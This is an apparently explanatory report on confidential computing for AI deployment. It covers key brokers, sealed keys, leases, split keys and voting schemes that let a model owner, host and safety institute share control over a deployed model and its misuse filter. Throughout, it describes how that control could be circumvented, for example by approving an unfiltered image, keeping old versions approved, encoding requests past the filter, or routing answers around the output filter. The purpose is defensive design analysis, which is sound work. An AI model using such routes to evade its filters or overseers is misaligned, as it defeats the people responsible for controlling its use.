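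The key vault can be on the customer's premises, even though the customer must not get the key, if the vault is itself tamper-resistant and the owner alone controls the settings for its model. But the vault is then a second target, and an attacker can break into it without attacking the enclave. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. Such an administrator could quietly add 86 to *A* and unlock the weights for the edited filter, even with all the hardware working properly.

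NVIDIA also excludes harmful software that the owner puts in the image, flaws in the program that runs the model, and an application that logs its users' requests. NVIDIA thinks the parties usually don't need to read each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, measurements, network paths and logging rules. It accepts that high-assurance deployments may need a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build. Those deployments would presumably include any in which a safety institute is accountable for a filter.

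The bigger difficulty for shared governance is that the institute does not appear in the table. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, the design is meant to ensure that the owner "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". If the owner registers the measurement of an image without the filter, the broker will release *K* to that image, as intended. NVIDIA's *Scope* excludes guardrails, training and fine-tuning. So the architecture addresses theft by the host, but an agreement like the one in the invented case also requires that nobody can change *A* without the institute's approval.

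The design is also fairly new. NVIDIA and Fortanix validated it on Dell servers, each with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and enough memory for several hundred billion weights at one byte each. NVIDIA also lists larger servers as supported. Under "gaps to production readiness", it notes that the standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term release of a common server operating system, lack some of what the host needs for AMD's and Intel's enclaves, so engineers must install special builds or use a later version.

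### Sealing a key for the next start

If an enclave must request *K* from the broker at every start, the model cannot start while the broker is down, and a site without an outside connection needs its own broker. Sealing avoids these repeated requests by encrypting data so that only a given enclave, or software from a given signer, can decrypt it. An enclave that has received *K* once can seal it, store it on the host's disk and recover it after a restart without contacting anyone.

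The processor derives the sealing key from a secret inside the chip and from the identity of the software that asks:

*K*(seal) = *H*(chip secret ‖ identity)

Nobody has to store this key, because the chip can compute it again whenever the same software requests it. The key depends on both the software and the chip, so a different program can't open the data, and the host can't open the sealed file on another machine. If the processor breaks, the sealed copy of *K* is lost, but this is only a nuisance because the owner still has the original.

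The software's identity can be defined as its exact measurement. Only the program that sealed *K* can then open it, which is what a suspicious safety institute would want. But any change to the software changes the measurement, so after a routine security patch, the new version can't open the *K* that the old version sealed. The operators must either have the old version pass the key to the new one while both are running, or request the key from the broker again.

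The alternative is to use the signer's public key as the identity. Intel's SGX offers both options. Sealing to a signer makes updates easy, because every version the signer has signed gets the same sealing key. It also means the signer can write a program whose only function is to open the sealed file and send *K* out, and the chip will treat this program like any other update.

In the invented case, suppose the software seals *K* to the owner's signature. The owner could then sign a version without the filter, which would unlock the weights on the data centre's machine without any broker being able to refuse it or the institute knowing. The owner already has the weights, but if the data centre were the signer, it could steal them. An institute that agrees to sealing by signer therefore needs a say in how the signing key is used to keep its veto.

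### Updates and old versions

NVIDIA's architecture takes the strict approach. A change to the kernel, a driver, the program that runs the model or any setting that affects policy changes the measurements, and the broker won't release the production key until someone approves the new values. This is useful to the institute because section one of its agreement with the owner might forbid changing the filter without consent, and a machine with an unapproved change can't get the key to unlock the weights.

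The same holds in an emergency. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the host restart or replace the virtual machine to restore service, but this emergency access does not give the host readable keys. If the repair changed a measured part, the key stays locked until the owner's side has reviewed and registered the result. So if an engineer disabled a filter to fix an outage and forgot to turn it back on, the model would no longer start. This is safer, but it requires someone with authority to approve changes to be available at any hour.

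New versions have to be approved, and old ones have to be removed. Suppose users learn to get past the filter by writing their requests in code. The owner writes a better filter, the institute approves it, and the new image has the toy value 26. The broker's list is now *A* = {05, 26}. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends keeping the values needed for a rollback (a return to the previous version if the new one fails), which any operator of a large service would want.

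But the host chooses which image to start. As long as 05 is on the list, the host can start that old image, with its weak filter, and the broker will send the key. The host could do the same if the old image had a flaw that let an attacker read the weights. The owner therefore has to remove 05 once the new version has proved reliable, or immediately if 05 has a flaw that could expose the weights, even though this leaves no earlier version to go back to. The minimum version *v* similarly blocks old firmware after AMD, Intel or NVIDIA fixes a flaw in a chip.

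A sealed key gets around all of this, since the old image can open it without going through the broker. Intel SGX includes a security version number in the sealing key, so a program can compute the keys of older versions but not of newer ones. This protects whatever the new version seals, but not a copy of the disk that the host made before the update, because the old program can still open the old file on the same chip. An old copy of a customer's changing records may be of little use, but an old copy of a model's sealed key still unlocks the same weights. An owner who wants to withdraw a flawed version should probably not allow sealing of *K*, or should treat every machine that has a sealed copy as permanently approved.

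Expiry also guards against approval that may rest on outdated information. The verifier relies on manufacturers for certificates, lists of revoked certificates and known good firmware values. A site without an internet connection has to store copies of the GPU's values in advance, and a stored copy won't reflect anything NVIDIA has since withdrawn. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a new installation to pass a test showing that attestation fails when this information is missing or expired. The expiry date then limits how long an offline site can keep trusting a chip that connected sites no longer trust.

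### A key that has already left

Suppose the enclave receives *K* at nine o'clock and the owner disables *K* in the vault at ten. The broker then refuses every request, but the enclave makes none because it already has the key and the weights are on the GPU. The model keeps answering until something restarts the machine, which could be months later.

In NVIDIA's tests, decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup" if an owner has disabled a key. Emergency disablement in the same architecture stops the release of keys. Neither measure affects an enclave that is already running.

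The owner could ask the host to switch the machine off, but this works only if the host cooperates, which is unlikely if a dispute with the host led to the withdrawal. The owner could also have the enclave's software listen for a stop message, but the message has to cross the host's network, where the host can block it.

With a lease, the broker releases the key for a fixed period, say one hour, and the agreed software erases the key and the weights from memory unless it passes a new attestation before the hour is up. A host that cuts the connection therefore only makes the model stop sooner. Once the owner decides to withdraw, the model can run for at most the rest of the lease. With forty machines and a one-hour lease, the broker handles 960 renewals a day, which is a trivial load, but the whole service stops if the broker is down for more than an hour. A hospital would therefore want a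 longer lease than a safety institute would.

The enclave's software enforces the lease, not the chip. This is acceptable only because the owner and the institute can check that software before they release the first key. The software also needs a clock that the host can't slow down. Recent AMD and Intel processors can supply a confidential virtual machine with a counter that the host can't adjust, but the image has to use it. The software must also stop when a regular check-in is missed. In NVIDIA's tested set-up, operators monitor an attestation "heartbeat", and a missed beat alerts them that something is wrong, but the alert alone doesn't withdraw access to the weights.

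A lease doesn't help if the key or the weights have already leaked. The owner can encrypt the weights again with a new key *K′*, and vendors recommend replacing keys periodically anyway. But the host may have kept the old file *C*, and anyone with that file and the old key *K* can still decrypt the same weights. A new key can protect the next model, but for the current one, revocation can only stop unmodified copies of the software, not the use of stolen weights.

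### An attempt at a common standard

A company that wants to place its model with several hosts would have to repeat these arrangements for each vendor's broker. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI inside enclaves, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. A model's builder signs a statement of the conditions for decrypting its weights, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. An OPAQUE executive said that, unlike most products in the field, the standard "protects the model from the customer".

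*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange much like NVIDIA's, in which the broker wraps the key for a specific launch of the enclave. According to the article, the builder can also withdraw access later, though the limits just described apply if the model is already running.

OPAQUE published the standard as a developer preview, with a software kit and 91 tests. The tests are in four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, and all of them pass. But they use synthetic evidence, meaning made-up attestation reports and root certificates, and they skip the cryptographic checking of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the enclave's side in a single ordinary program, with a placeholder for the key. The tests show that the code accepts and refuses in the right cases, which is useful because a logical error in the broker would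 be disastrous, but they provide no evidence about any actual chip.

Pogorelec reports OPAQUE's claims that it has also run the exchange on real hardware (an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds) and that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds should let outsiders check that the program they received came from the published code. Pogorelec notes that the broker cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip.

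### Closed models on other people's machines

Some companies already sell closed models this way, or say they do. The best-known case is Google, which offers Gemini, its main family of models, on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and supported confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. A later NVIDIA announcement describes Gemini on its Blackwell GPUs as "in preview" there, which usually means customers can try it before the full release.

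The publicity is mostly about protecting customers, and NVIDIA stresses that their prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. When it announced the partnership in 2025, NVIDIA added that model owners can protect themselves against unauthorised access and tampering. This describes what the hardware permits, but not who runs the key broker for Gemini, what the conditions for releasing the keys are, or whether a customer can check those conditions. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* calls the infrastructure "fully managed", so a customer may own the building but have little control over the machine. If so, the enclave is only one of several barriers between the customer and the weights.

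NVIDIA lists two more cases on its customer examples page. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, works with Dell to protect its weights on Blackwell GPUs in companies' own data centres. Deepgram, which makes speech recognition models, uses Fortanix's software to keep its weights and customers' audio encrypted on the premises of regulated businesses. NVIDIA sells the chips and describes each case in only one sentence. The descriptions are reasonable evidence that developers are deploying closed weights in enclaves outside their own buildings, but weak evidence of how well the protection works or how many customers use it.

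Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on design principles and security risks. Anthropic describes confidential inference as a set of tools for processing encrypted data and showing that only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read it. It gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting the tools, and Irregular names both this and the privacy of users' data. Anthropic wrote that it was "researching and building" the technology but did not announce a service, so its work belongs with the designs.

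According to the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Anthropic is probably building such a service, and there is about a 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027. The post also gives a good reason why an owner might want enclaves even on its own servers. If the weights are readable only inside the boundary that protects users' requests, a thief has to break that boundary to get them, and an employee with ordinary access to the servers can't simply copy the file.

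Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses similar hardware for nearly the opposite purpose. Its Model Vault gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models, and since 16 September 2026 customers have been able to run it in enclaves at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the aim is to keep customers' data from the cloud provider and from Cohere. Here it is the customer who needs proof before sharing secret data, in this case the prompt.

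According to Cohere, every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. Intel's attestation service holds the approved values for comparison. Cohere plans to publish the whole system's code so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Until Cohere publishes the code, a customer can learn that the approved program is running but has to trust Cohere about what that program does with a prompt.

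The parties in the invented case need both kinds of protection. NVIDIA says its architecture provides both, and nothing in the hardware prevents this. But an owner that cannot read the requests cannot check them for misuse, so the filter inside the enclave has to catch what the owner's staff would otherwise have noticed.

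## How can several parties share control over the model?

In a standard cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. Trask and colleagues solve it with an enclave. One millionaire rents the enclave and starts a short open-source program in it that accepts one number from each of them, announces who has more, deletes both numbers and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and check that the measurement in the attestation report matches it before sending their bank balances over encrypted channels.

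Suppose the balances are 40 million and 65 million. The poorer millionaire learns from the answer that the other has more than 40 million. If the program accepted further attempts, he could enter 50, 60 and 70 million in turn and learn that the other has between 60 and 70 million. So the two have to agree on how often the program runs as well as on what it computes.

### When the code is secret too

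The millionaires can resolve any concerns by reading the program, because only their numbers are secret. Testing a closed model also requires the owner's code to run the model and the evaluator's code to score the answers, and both may contain trade secrets. If the evaluator can't read the owner's code, they can't tell whether it copies the test questions to somewhere the owner can see them.

Trask and colleagues propose that each party show most of its code and hide the rest. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. The list contains basic operations from public libraries such as PyTorch, like adding two arrays of numbers. It excludes anything that could send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be sure that the hidden code can do nothing else, without learning how the owner's model combines these operations.

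This assumes that the owner's secrets are all in how it combines basic operations, not in the operations themselves. The assumption holds if the owner has written everything with public libraries. In the trial with Google's Gemini, replacing Google's proprietary routines was too much work, so the evaluator accepted a set-up that exempted some of the code from both inspection and the allow-list.

A single overlooked function that can write to an outside file would also defeat the allow-list. Hidden code can misuse the approved output too. An evaluator's scoring code could use only arithmetic and still return a "score" whose digits encode some of the weights. One 64-bit score can hold only eight weights at one byte each, which is harmless for a model with billions of them, but a long list of scores could leak many more, so the parties also need to limit the size of the results. The allow-list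 restricts where data can go, but it does not ensure that the code runs the computation it is supposed to run. An owner could hide a second, better-behaved model made entirely of permitted additions and multiplications.

### Approving each computation

PySyft, OpenMined's software, requires every party to approve a computation before the enclave runs it. Suppose the safety institute in the invented case wants to ask the company's model 500 secret questions about pathogens. Each side first provides a mock asset, a stand-in with the same format as the real one. The institute might supply five invented questions, and the company a tiny model that accepts the same requests and returns nonsense. The institute's researcher can then write and debug the test without seeing the weights.

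The researcher submits the finished code with policies on what goes in, what comes out and how the code may run. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains how users can write their own policies. In the first trial, in 2024, Trask and colleagues had each organisation review the code and policies separately and sign all the code that would run. A shared log recorded what everyone did. The real model and questions entered the enclave only after both sides had approved.

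The parties decide in advance whether one or both of them will receive the result. In the 2024 trial, only the researcher who had started the test received it. This choice matters because a sole recipient can disclose results selectively. A company could hide bad scores, and an evaluator could publish only the most alarming ones.

Older versions of PySyft relied heavily on reviewers to catch malicious code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, describes a flaw in versions up to 0.9.5. The software did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, such as reading files or running system commands. Once someone approved the code, it ran inside the server's own process without proper isolation. A reviewer who missed one malicious line could have given an attacker control of the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. Attestation does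 not protect against this, because a report on the flawed version would still be valid. The Gemini trial used a later version, 0.10.

Reviewing is also slow. In the 2024 trial, preparing and approving a tiny test took nearly all of a 28-minute session, even with everyone on one call. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a design study connected with OpenMined, drew on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, NGOs, policy advisers and academics. It includes prototypes of a simplified view for people who don't read code and a voting page where each party could read what a computation was for, discuss it and vote "yay" or "nay". The study found that collaborations struggled mainly with organisation and interpretation, even when the enclave worked as intended.

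The parties cannot meet to approve every request to a customer-facing service, which may get thousands an hour. They can instead approve the whole service as a single long computation, but then they no longer decide on individual uses.

### Splitting the key

For a service that runs continuously, the parties can share control of *K*, the key that decrypts the weights. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

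Let *K* be 5, and let all arithmetic be modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Whoever splits the key picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line

*f(x)* = 5 + 3*x* (mod 17)

The owner receives *f*(1) = 8, the host *f*(2) = 11 and the institute *f*(3) = 14. The key is the line's value at zero, and nobody receives that. (These three values are all below 17, so taking the remainder doesn't change them. A fourth party would get *f*(4) = 17, which becomes 0.)

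Any two of them can recover the key. The owner and the host can combine their shares to find the slope, 11 − 8 = 3, then go back one step from the owner's point to get the key, 8 − 3 = 5. The owner and the institute find the same slope, (14 − 8) / (3 − 1) = 3, and therefore the same key, 8 − 3 = 5.

A single share reveals nothing about the key. The host knows only that *K* plus twice the slope leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17, and every possible key from 0 to 16 fits some slope. For example, a key of 12 fits a slope of 8, because 12 + 16 = 28, which leaves 11. The scheme uses remainders because, with ordinary whole numbers, the host could work out that *K* is odd, since 11 minus an even number is odd. Real systems use the same method with numbers of around 256 bits. To require three shares instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line.

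Splitting *K* into shares protects it only until the shares are combined. If the owner and the institute combined them on an ordinary laptop, whoever controlled the laptop could copy *K* and decrypt the weights at any later time without asking anyone. The shares must therefore be combined inside an attested enclave that runs the agreed software. Each holder checks the attestation report to make sure it is not helping to unlock a version without the filter, and then encrypts its share with the enclave's public key.

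Turnkey, a company that manages cryptographic keys for other businesses, uses this arrangement. Turnkey's *manifest sets and share sets* describes one group that approves every new deployment and another that holds the shares. Any change to the program or its settings requires a new approval. At least two holders must contribute their shares, which come together only in an enclave. According to Turnkey's *quorum deployments*, the operators build each new release themselves and compare the result with the attestation before they send their shares.

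Some methods never reassemble the key. *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (2026) describes schemes in which each party uses its share to compute part of a decryption or signature, and the parties then combine the results. These schemes are well suited to signing, because the owner and the institute could jointly sign a new filter without either having the whole signing key. Joint signing would also keep a single signer from unlocking a sealed *K*. The schemes are less useful for decrypting the weights, because decryption produces readable weights, which still need an enclave.

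In a scheme that needs *k* of *n* shares, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block everyone by refusing. With 2-of-3, two holders can still unlock the model if the third loses its share or is unavailable. But the owner and the host could also unlock a version without the filter, and the host and the institute could unlock a version that copies out the weights, so neither the institute nor the owner should accept this scheme. A 2-of-2 split between the owner and the institute suits the invented case better. The host doesn't need a share, because it can already stop the model by cutting the power.

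### Voting on the rules

Relying on people to supply key shares is inconvenient when a machine restarts in the middle of the night. The alternative is to run the key broker in its own enclave and have it release *K* automatically to any version of the software that the parties have voted to approve.

Gregor, Ozga and colleagues built such a broker, called PALAEMON, and described it in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020). Each application has a policy that lists the permitted measurements and machines, and the secrets the application can receive. The policy can also name a board. When an authorised client asks to read or change the policy, PALAEMON contacts each board member's approval service, which returns yes or no. A board member can be a person, a program that analyses the source code, or an organisation that vets software for others. A person should log in with two forms of identification,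 one of them biometric.

The number of approvals needed depends on how many members might be dishonest or careless. If at most *f* members are, then *f* + 1 approvals must include at least one from a trustworthy member. With three members and *f* = 1, two approvals are enough. But the institute mainly worries that the owner and the host would both earn more with a looser filter, so *f* = 2 and all three must approve. Gregor and colleagues say that unanimity is the usual practice, and PALAEMON also allows vetoes for particular members.

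To update an application, the board approves adding a new measurement to the policy. Old versions also need to be removed, and PALAEMON simplifies this when several applications depend on the same component, such as a Python interpreter. The component's supplier can keep a list of safe versions, and each application runs only with versions that both the supplier's policy and its own policy allow. A supplier that discovers a flaw can disable the bad version everywhere without waiting for any board. This power also lets the supplier stop other people's services, so the parties should decide whether to grant it.

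The host might try to undo a vote by restoring an old copy of the broker's database. To prevent this, PALAEMON increases a counter in the hardware each time it starts and updates the matching number in its database only when it shuts down properly. At the next start it compares the two and refuses to run if they differ. They also differ after a crash, so a power cut looks the same as an attack. Gregor and colleagues chose safety over availability, and they do not try to defend against attacks that only stop the service.

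The voting software is fast. An approval service on another continent took up to 1.36 seconds to respond, so any significant delay comes from the people voting. A company that converts handwritten documents into text has used PALAEMON in production to protect its models from its customers and the customers' images from the company. The average time to process an image rose from 323 to 1,202 milliseconds, which the company found acceptable.

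*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system that lets the parties write their own constitution. One or more operators run a group of enclaves that keep identical records, and a separate set of members governs them. The constitution is a program that lists the possible actions and the votes needed for each. A member signs a proposal, such as allowing a new version of the code, the others vote, and the enclaves carry out the proposal if it passes. By default, a proposal needs the votes of more than half of the members. The system records every proposal and vote, with its signature, in a log that outsiders can read even when the application's data is encrypted. If a bad filter caused harm, an investigator could find out who had voted for it.

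Different actions can require different votes. In the invented case, the owner and the institute might both have to approve a new version, while the host alone could add or replace machines. Howard and colleagues mention both kinds of rule as options.

Members can also vote to change the constitution, which puts its safeguards at risk. Suppose the constitution gives the institute a veto over new filters but can be amended by a simple majority. The owner and the host can then repeal the veto and approve an unfiltered version. If votes on filters went by majority, they could achieve the same by admitting two friendly new members. A veto is secure only if it also covers amendments and membership.

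Shared control must also cover recovery. A group of five enclaves can lose two and keep running, because a majority remains. If three fail, the members have to restart the service. They combine their shares inside an enclave, using Shamir's method, to recover the key to the service's encrypted records. The members can vote to change the number of shares needed, so a majority could lower it. The recovered service has a new public identity, which lets users notice that it was restarted and that some recent records may be missing. An operator that runs all five enclaves can still switch them all off, though Howard and colleagues assume that it won't do so deliberately.

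*TeeDAO* (2026) extends voting to the enclaves. A committee of enclaves uses attestation results and evidence of misbehaviour to decide which members to admit, quarantine or remove, and publishes a record that outsiders can verify. This could help a large service react quickly to a compromised machine, though somebody still has to write the rules the committee applies.

### Rules that stay with the data

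All these designs require someone to examine a program and approve its hash. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Styx*, consider this impractical when programs are complicated, proprietary and always changing. They also want the rules on data to keep applying to anything made from it, such as a model that a company trains on it.

Styx packages each piece of data with its policy and encrypts both. To use the data, a program must run in a sandbox inside the enclave. The sandbox controls everything the program reads and writes. Trusted software around the sandbox opens the packages, checks their policies and gives the program access only if every policy permits it. When the program produces a result, the software checks the policies again and packages the result with a policy of its own.

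In the main example, three hospitals train a cancer model together. Hospital A has 100 patient records, and B and C have 50 each. A limits its own share of the training data to 60%, B to 30% and C to 40%. If all three take part, their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, so training can start. Without C, A would supply 66.7% and B 33.3%, both over their limits, so the software blocks training.

The finished model belongs to a joint body and has its own rules, including a limit of ten queries a minute for Hospital A and five each for B and C. Hospital A may fine-tune the model on its own patients' data and keep the new version to itself. A can add rules to the new version but must retain all the old ones. If A adds a rule that admits an outside hospital, the old rule against outside hospitals still excludes it, and if A deletes that old rule, the software won't release the new model.

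The hospitals can also agree that any one or more of them who together hold a certain share of control may change the rules. Suppose each hospital's share is proportional to the data it supplies. At a threshold of 50%, A can change the rules alone. At 60%, A needs one of the others, and B and C cannot change them without A. At 80%, all three must agree. The safety institute in the invented case supplies no data and would get no votes under this scheme, so it would need a veto written into the policy. A customer who fine-tuned the model could then not use the new version to escape the filter.

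Zhao and colleagues ran a small evaluation, training a simple classifier on nine copies of a public breast cancer dataset, three for each hospital. Fetching a key with attestation took about 135 milliseconds, and checking the policies and packaging the model took about two milliseconds each. General computation in the sandbox was about 2.2 times slower than normal. The slowdown shrank to 1.03 times when the sandboxed program passed its heavy computation to a trusted library outside the sandbox, but the parties have to trust that library too.

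The prototype uses Intel's SGX and can't enforce policies on GPUs, so it isn't ready for a large language model. Zhao and colleagues also don't address programs that leak data indirectly, for example by varying the load on the processor. Styx reduces the need to examine programs but doesn't remove it. The hospitals in the example still have to approve programs by hash, because the policy places no other limit on what a query can return, and only the approved query program ensures that the output is an answer and not a copy of the model.

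### Who can do what in the invented case?

For the table, we assume that the owner and the institute both approve each computation in the first design. In the second, the owner, the host and the institute each hold one key share. In the third, the owner and the institute each have a veto over the list of approved versions.

| | Approval of each computation | 2-of-3 key | Vote on approved versions |
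|---|---|---|---|
| Start the model | Owner and institute together | Any two | Host, with any approved version |
| Stop the model | Host | Host | Host |
| Change the filter | Owner and institute together | Any two, so possibly without the institute | Owner and institute together |
| Patch an urgent flaw | Owner and institute together | Any two | Owner and institute together |
| Block everyone's changes | Owner or institute | Any two | Owner or institute |

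In all three designs, the host can also prevent a start by leaving the machine off.

Styx would fit the last column if the policy on the weights listed the approved programs and gave the owner and the institute a veto over changes. The host could then start any program the policy allowed.

Sharing control over starting the model does not give the parties control over each use of it, because an enclave that already has the key can answer requests without further shares. The share holders may not have to take part in the next start either. *qos_core 0.7.0*, the documentation for part of Turnkey's system, describes how a running enclave can pass the key to a new one after checking that the new one matches an approved configuration. Whether the institute holds a key or a vote, it controls individual answers only through the software it approved, so the filter has to be inside that software. If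 the owner keeps a readable copy of the weights elsewhere, the parties share control only over the deployment in the data centre.

Any arrangement with vetoes can delay urgent fixes. Suppose someone discovers on a Saturday night that a certain phrase gets past the filter. The owner can write a fix within an hour, but it can't run until the institute approves it. The institute's approval service could automatically accept any update that leaves the filter's measurement unchanged, but this fix would change it. Automatic approval would also be risky, because a new operating system could send requests around an unchanged filter.

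It would be better to approve a stricter fallback filter in advance and make restrictions easier to tighten than to loosen. A constitution could require both parties' approval to add a version but let either party remove one. The institute could then withdraw the flawed filter on Saturday night, and the host would have to switch to the fallback at the next restart, or sooner if the key is on a short lease. However, either party could also shut down the service by removing every version, which is a much greater power than refusing a change.

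The owner may want a new filter that blocks fewer harmless medical questions, while the institute thinks the new filter is too weak. If approved versions stay approved until someone votes to remove them, the old filter keeps running during the deadlock, which suits the institute. If both parties must regularly renew the key's lease, the deadlock stops the service, and the owner loses revenue while the institute loses very little. An owner would be unwise to sign the second kind of agreement without some way to settle disputes. The parties could give the third share of a 2-of-3 key to an arbitrator instead of the host. The owner and the institute could still act together, and if they disagreed, either could proceed with the arbitrator's support. The institute would no longer have an absolute veto, but an arbitrator who checked each version before contributing a share could stop the owner from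 abandoning the filter.

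## Which rules on use and misuse can an enclave enforce?

An enclave can enforce a rule only if the software inside it can check compliance. A program can compare a date with a clock, a signature with a list, or a count with a limit, and get the right answer every time. Exact checks like these can enforce rules on who may use the model, how many requests each user gets, when permission expires, which code may run, and which version of the model answers. "No export of weights" is also an exact rule if it means that the program has no function for sending them out, although the model's permitted answers can still leak information.

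Applying the rule "Refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks" requires judgement. An enclave relies on a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to determine whether a question about growing bacteria falls under the rule, and classifiers make mistakes.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) tested both kinds of rule on a single prototype of the same name, which runs on Intel TDX and an H100. Regulators could use it to examine AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email) before companies release them. Exact checks compare each action the agent proposes with a plan made beforehand, and a separate language model judges whether a disclosure of personal data complies with European or American privacy law. The exact checks made no mistakes on proposed actions. The language model blocked between 81.8% and 100% of the unlawful disclosures, depending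 on which model was acting as the agent, and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. The tools returned only placeholder replies, so a real deployment could do worse.

Other rules depend on facts outside the enclave, such as "use this only for defensive research" or "do not pass the answers on". The enclave can check only the request and the answer. A user can lie about their purpose or later copy an answer into an email. The parties can sometimes replace such a rule with one that requires specific evidence. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a trusted third party confirms that a researcher's project is non-commercial, and the software then checks for that party's approval. The third party can still be deceived, but an auditor knows whom to ask about the approval.

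### A metered model in 2023

An early demonstration enforced one exact rule, a limit on queries. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" that leases a powerful model to a "borrower", who runs it on their own machines but should not get the weights. The custodian wants reliable figures on use and an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies this way.

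*Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, by the institute's startup partner Mithril Security, describes AIGovTool, software that ran in an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave started without a model, connected to the custodian's server, and received the model only after proving by attestation what it was running. The custodian set a limit on the number of queries. Before each query, the enclave checked the limit with the custodian's server, and a user who had reached it had to wait for the custodian to approve more. If the custodian switched its server off, the enclave refused all further queries.

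This amounts to a lease that lasts for one request, so every answer depends on the connection to the custodian. The budget also counted queries, not the computation each one required. That was adequate for the model in the demonstration, COVIDNet, which examines chest images. A language model may need a thousand times more computation for a long document than for a short question, so its meter should count tokens. The custodian alone set the budget, so the demonstration enforced an owner's terms without sharing control over them.

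The Future of Life Institute said that the demonstration was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because it ran on Intel's general-purpose processors and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Confidential virtual machines and protected GPUs have since removed most of the performance problem, but they have not ended the attacks. Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI, the software on which AIGovTool was built, and has moved to a successor that supports GPUs.

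### Writing rules that several programs can read

AIGovTool's query limit was part of its program, but parties with dozens of rules need to write them in a form that people can read and different systems can apply. Kassem and colleagues, some of whom work at Intel, NVIDIA and the benchmarking group MLCommons, complain that organisations keep inventing their own policy languages. They suggest three existing ones: ODRL, which describes rights over digital goods; XACML, which describes access control; and Rego, the language of the open-source program Open Policy Agent.

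*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and uses Rego for its policies. These policies combine simple conditions, such as which tool an agent calls, with what inputs, how many times, and whether the user has agreed. A policy could let an agent send at most three emails, each with the user's approval. It could also stop the agent from writing to a start-up file to open a back door on the user's computer. Omega is designed to apply these policies in a part of the machine that agents can't reach. The prototype did not yet have the hardware barrier between that part and the agents, so Bodea and colleagues tested the policies without it.

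In Kassem and colleagues' design, a user collects evidence, such as signatures, a payment receipt or an attestation report. A policy engine checks the evidence and issues a permission, and a "guardian" program that holds the data or model acts on the permission. The owner can change the policy without reinstalling the guardian, which is convenient for a marketplace. A safety institute should be careful with this design, because if the policy is stored outside the guardian, the guardian's measurement stays the same when the policy changes. The institute would have to check a hash of the policy as well, and its veto would have to cover the policy.

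None of these languages can define "help with making a pathogen". A policy can, for example, require a named classifier's score to be below 0.5, but whether the policy blocks such help then depends on the classifier.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a doctor in the invented case asks the model how a bacterial toxin damages the kidneys. Her software checks the enclave's attestation and sends the question encrypted, so the data centre handles only ciphertext.

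1. The enclave decrypts the request and checks the doctor's access token, a signed statement that her hospital may use the model until a certain date. It also checks that she has some of her allowance left.
2. The input filter scores the question for misuse. If the score is too high, the enclave prepares a refusal and skips to step 5.
3. The model writes an answer, following a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the owner adds to every request.
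4. The output filter scores the answer. Chat services usually send each word as soon as the model produces it, but here the answer has to wait until the filter has processed it.
5. The usage counter deducts the tokens that the request used and saves the new total.
6. The enclave adds a signed entry to the log and then releases the answer.

The enclave counts and logs each request before releasing the answer, because the host can cut the power at any moment. If it released the answer first, a well-timed power cut would leave no record of it. The host could also restore an older copy of the totals, so the enclave needs something like the hardware counter that PALAEMON uses.

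The owner and the institute then have to make sure that no request can go around a step. That depends on measuring settings and data as well as programs:

| Step | What to measure | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The program and the list of keys whose signatures it accepts | The host adds its own key and lets anyone in |
| Input filter | The program, its weights and the cut-off score | Someone raises the cut-off until the filter blocks nothing |
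| Model | The weights and the system prompt | The owner substitutes a cheaper or retrained model |
| Output filter | The same as for the input filter, and the route that answers take | A "fast mode" sends answers directly to users |
| Usage counter | The limits and the rule for resetting them | A restart sets every total to zero |
| Log | The program that writes it and the rule that no entry means no answer | The service keeps running with logging switched off |

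Gloria Z thinks gaps like these may be the most likely failure, because an adversary can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that the measurement must cover any optional features, environment variables and start-up arguments that affect what the software does.

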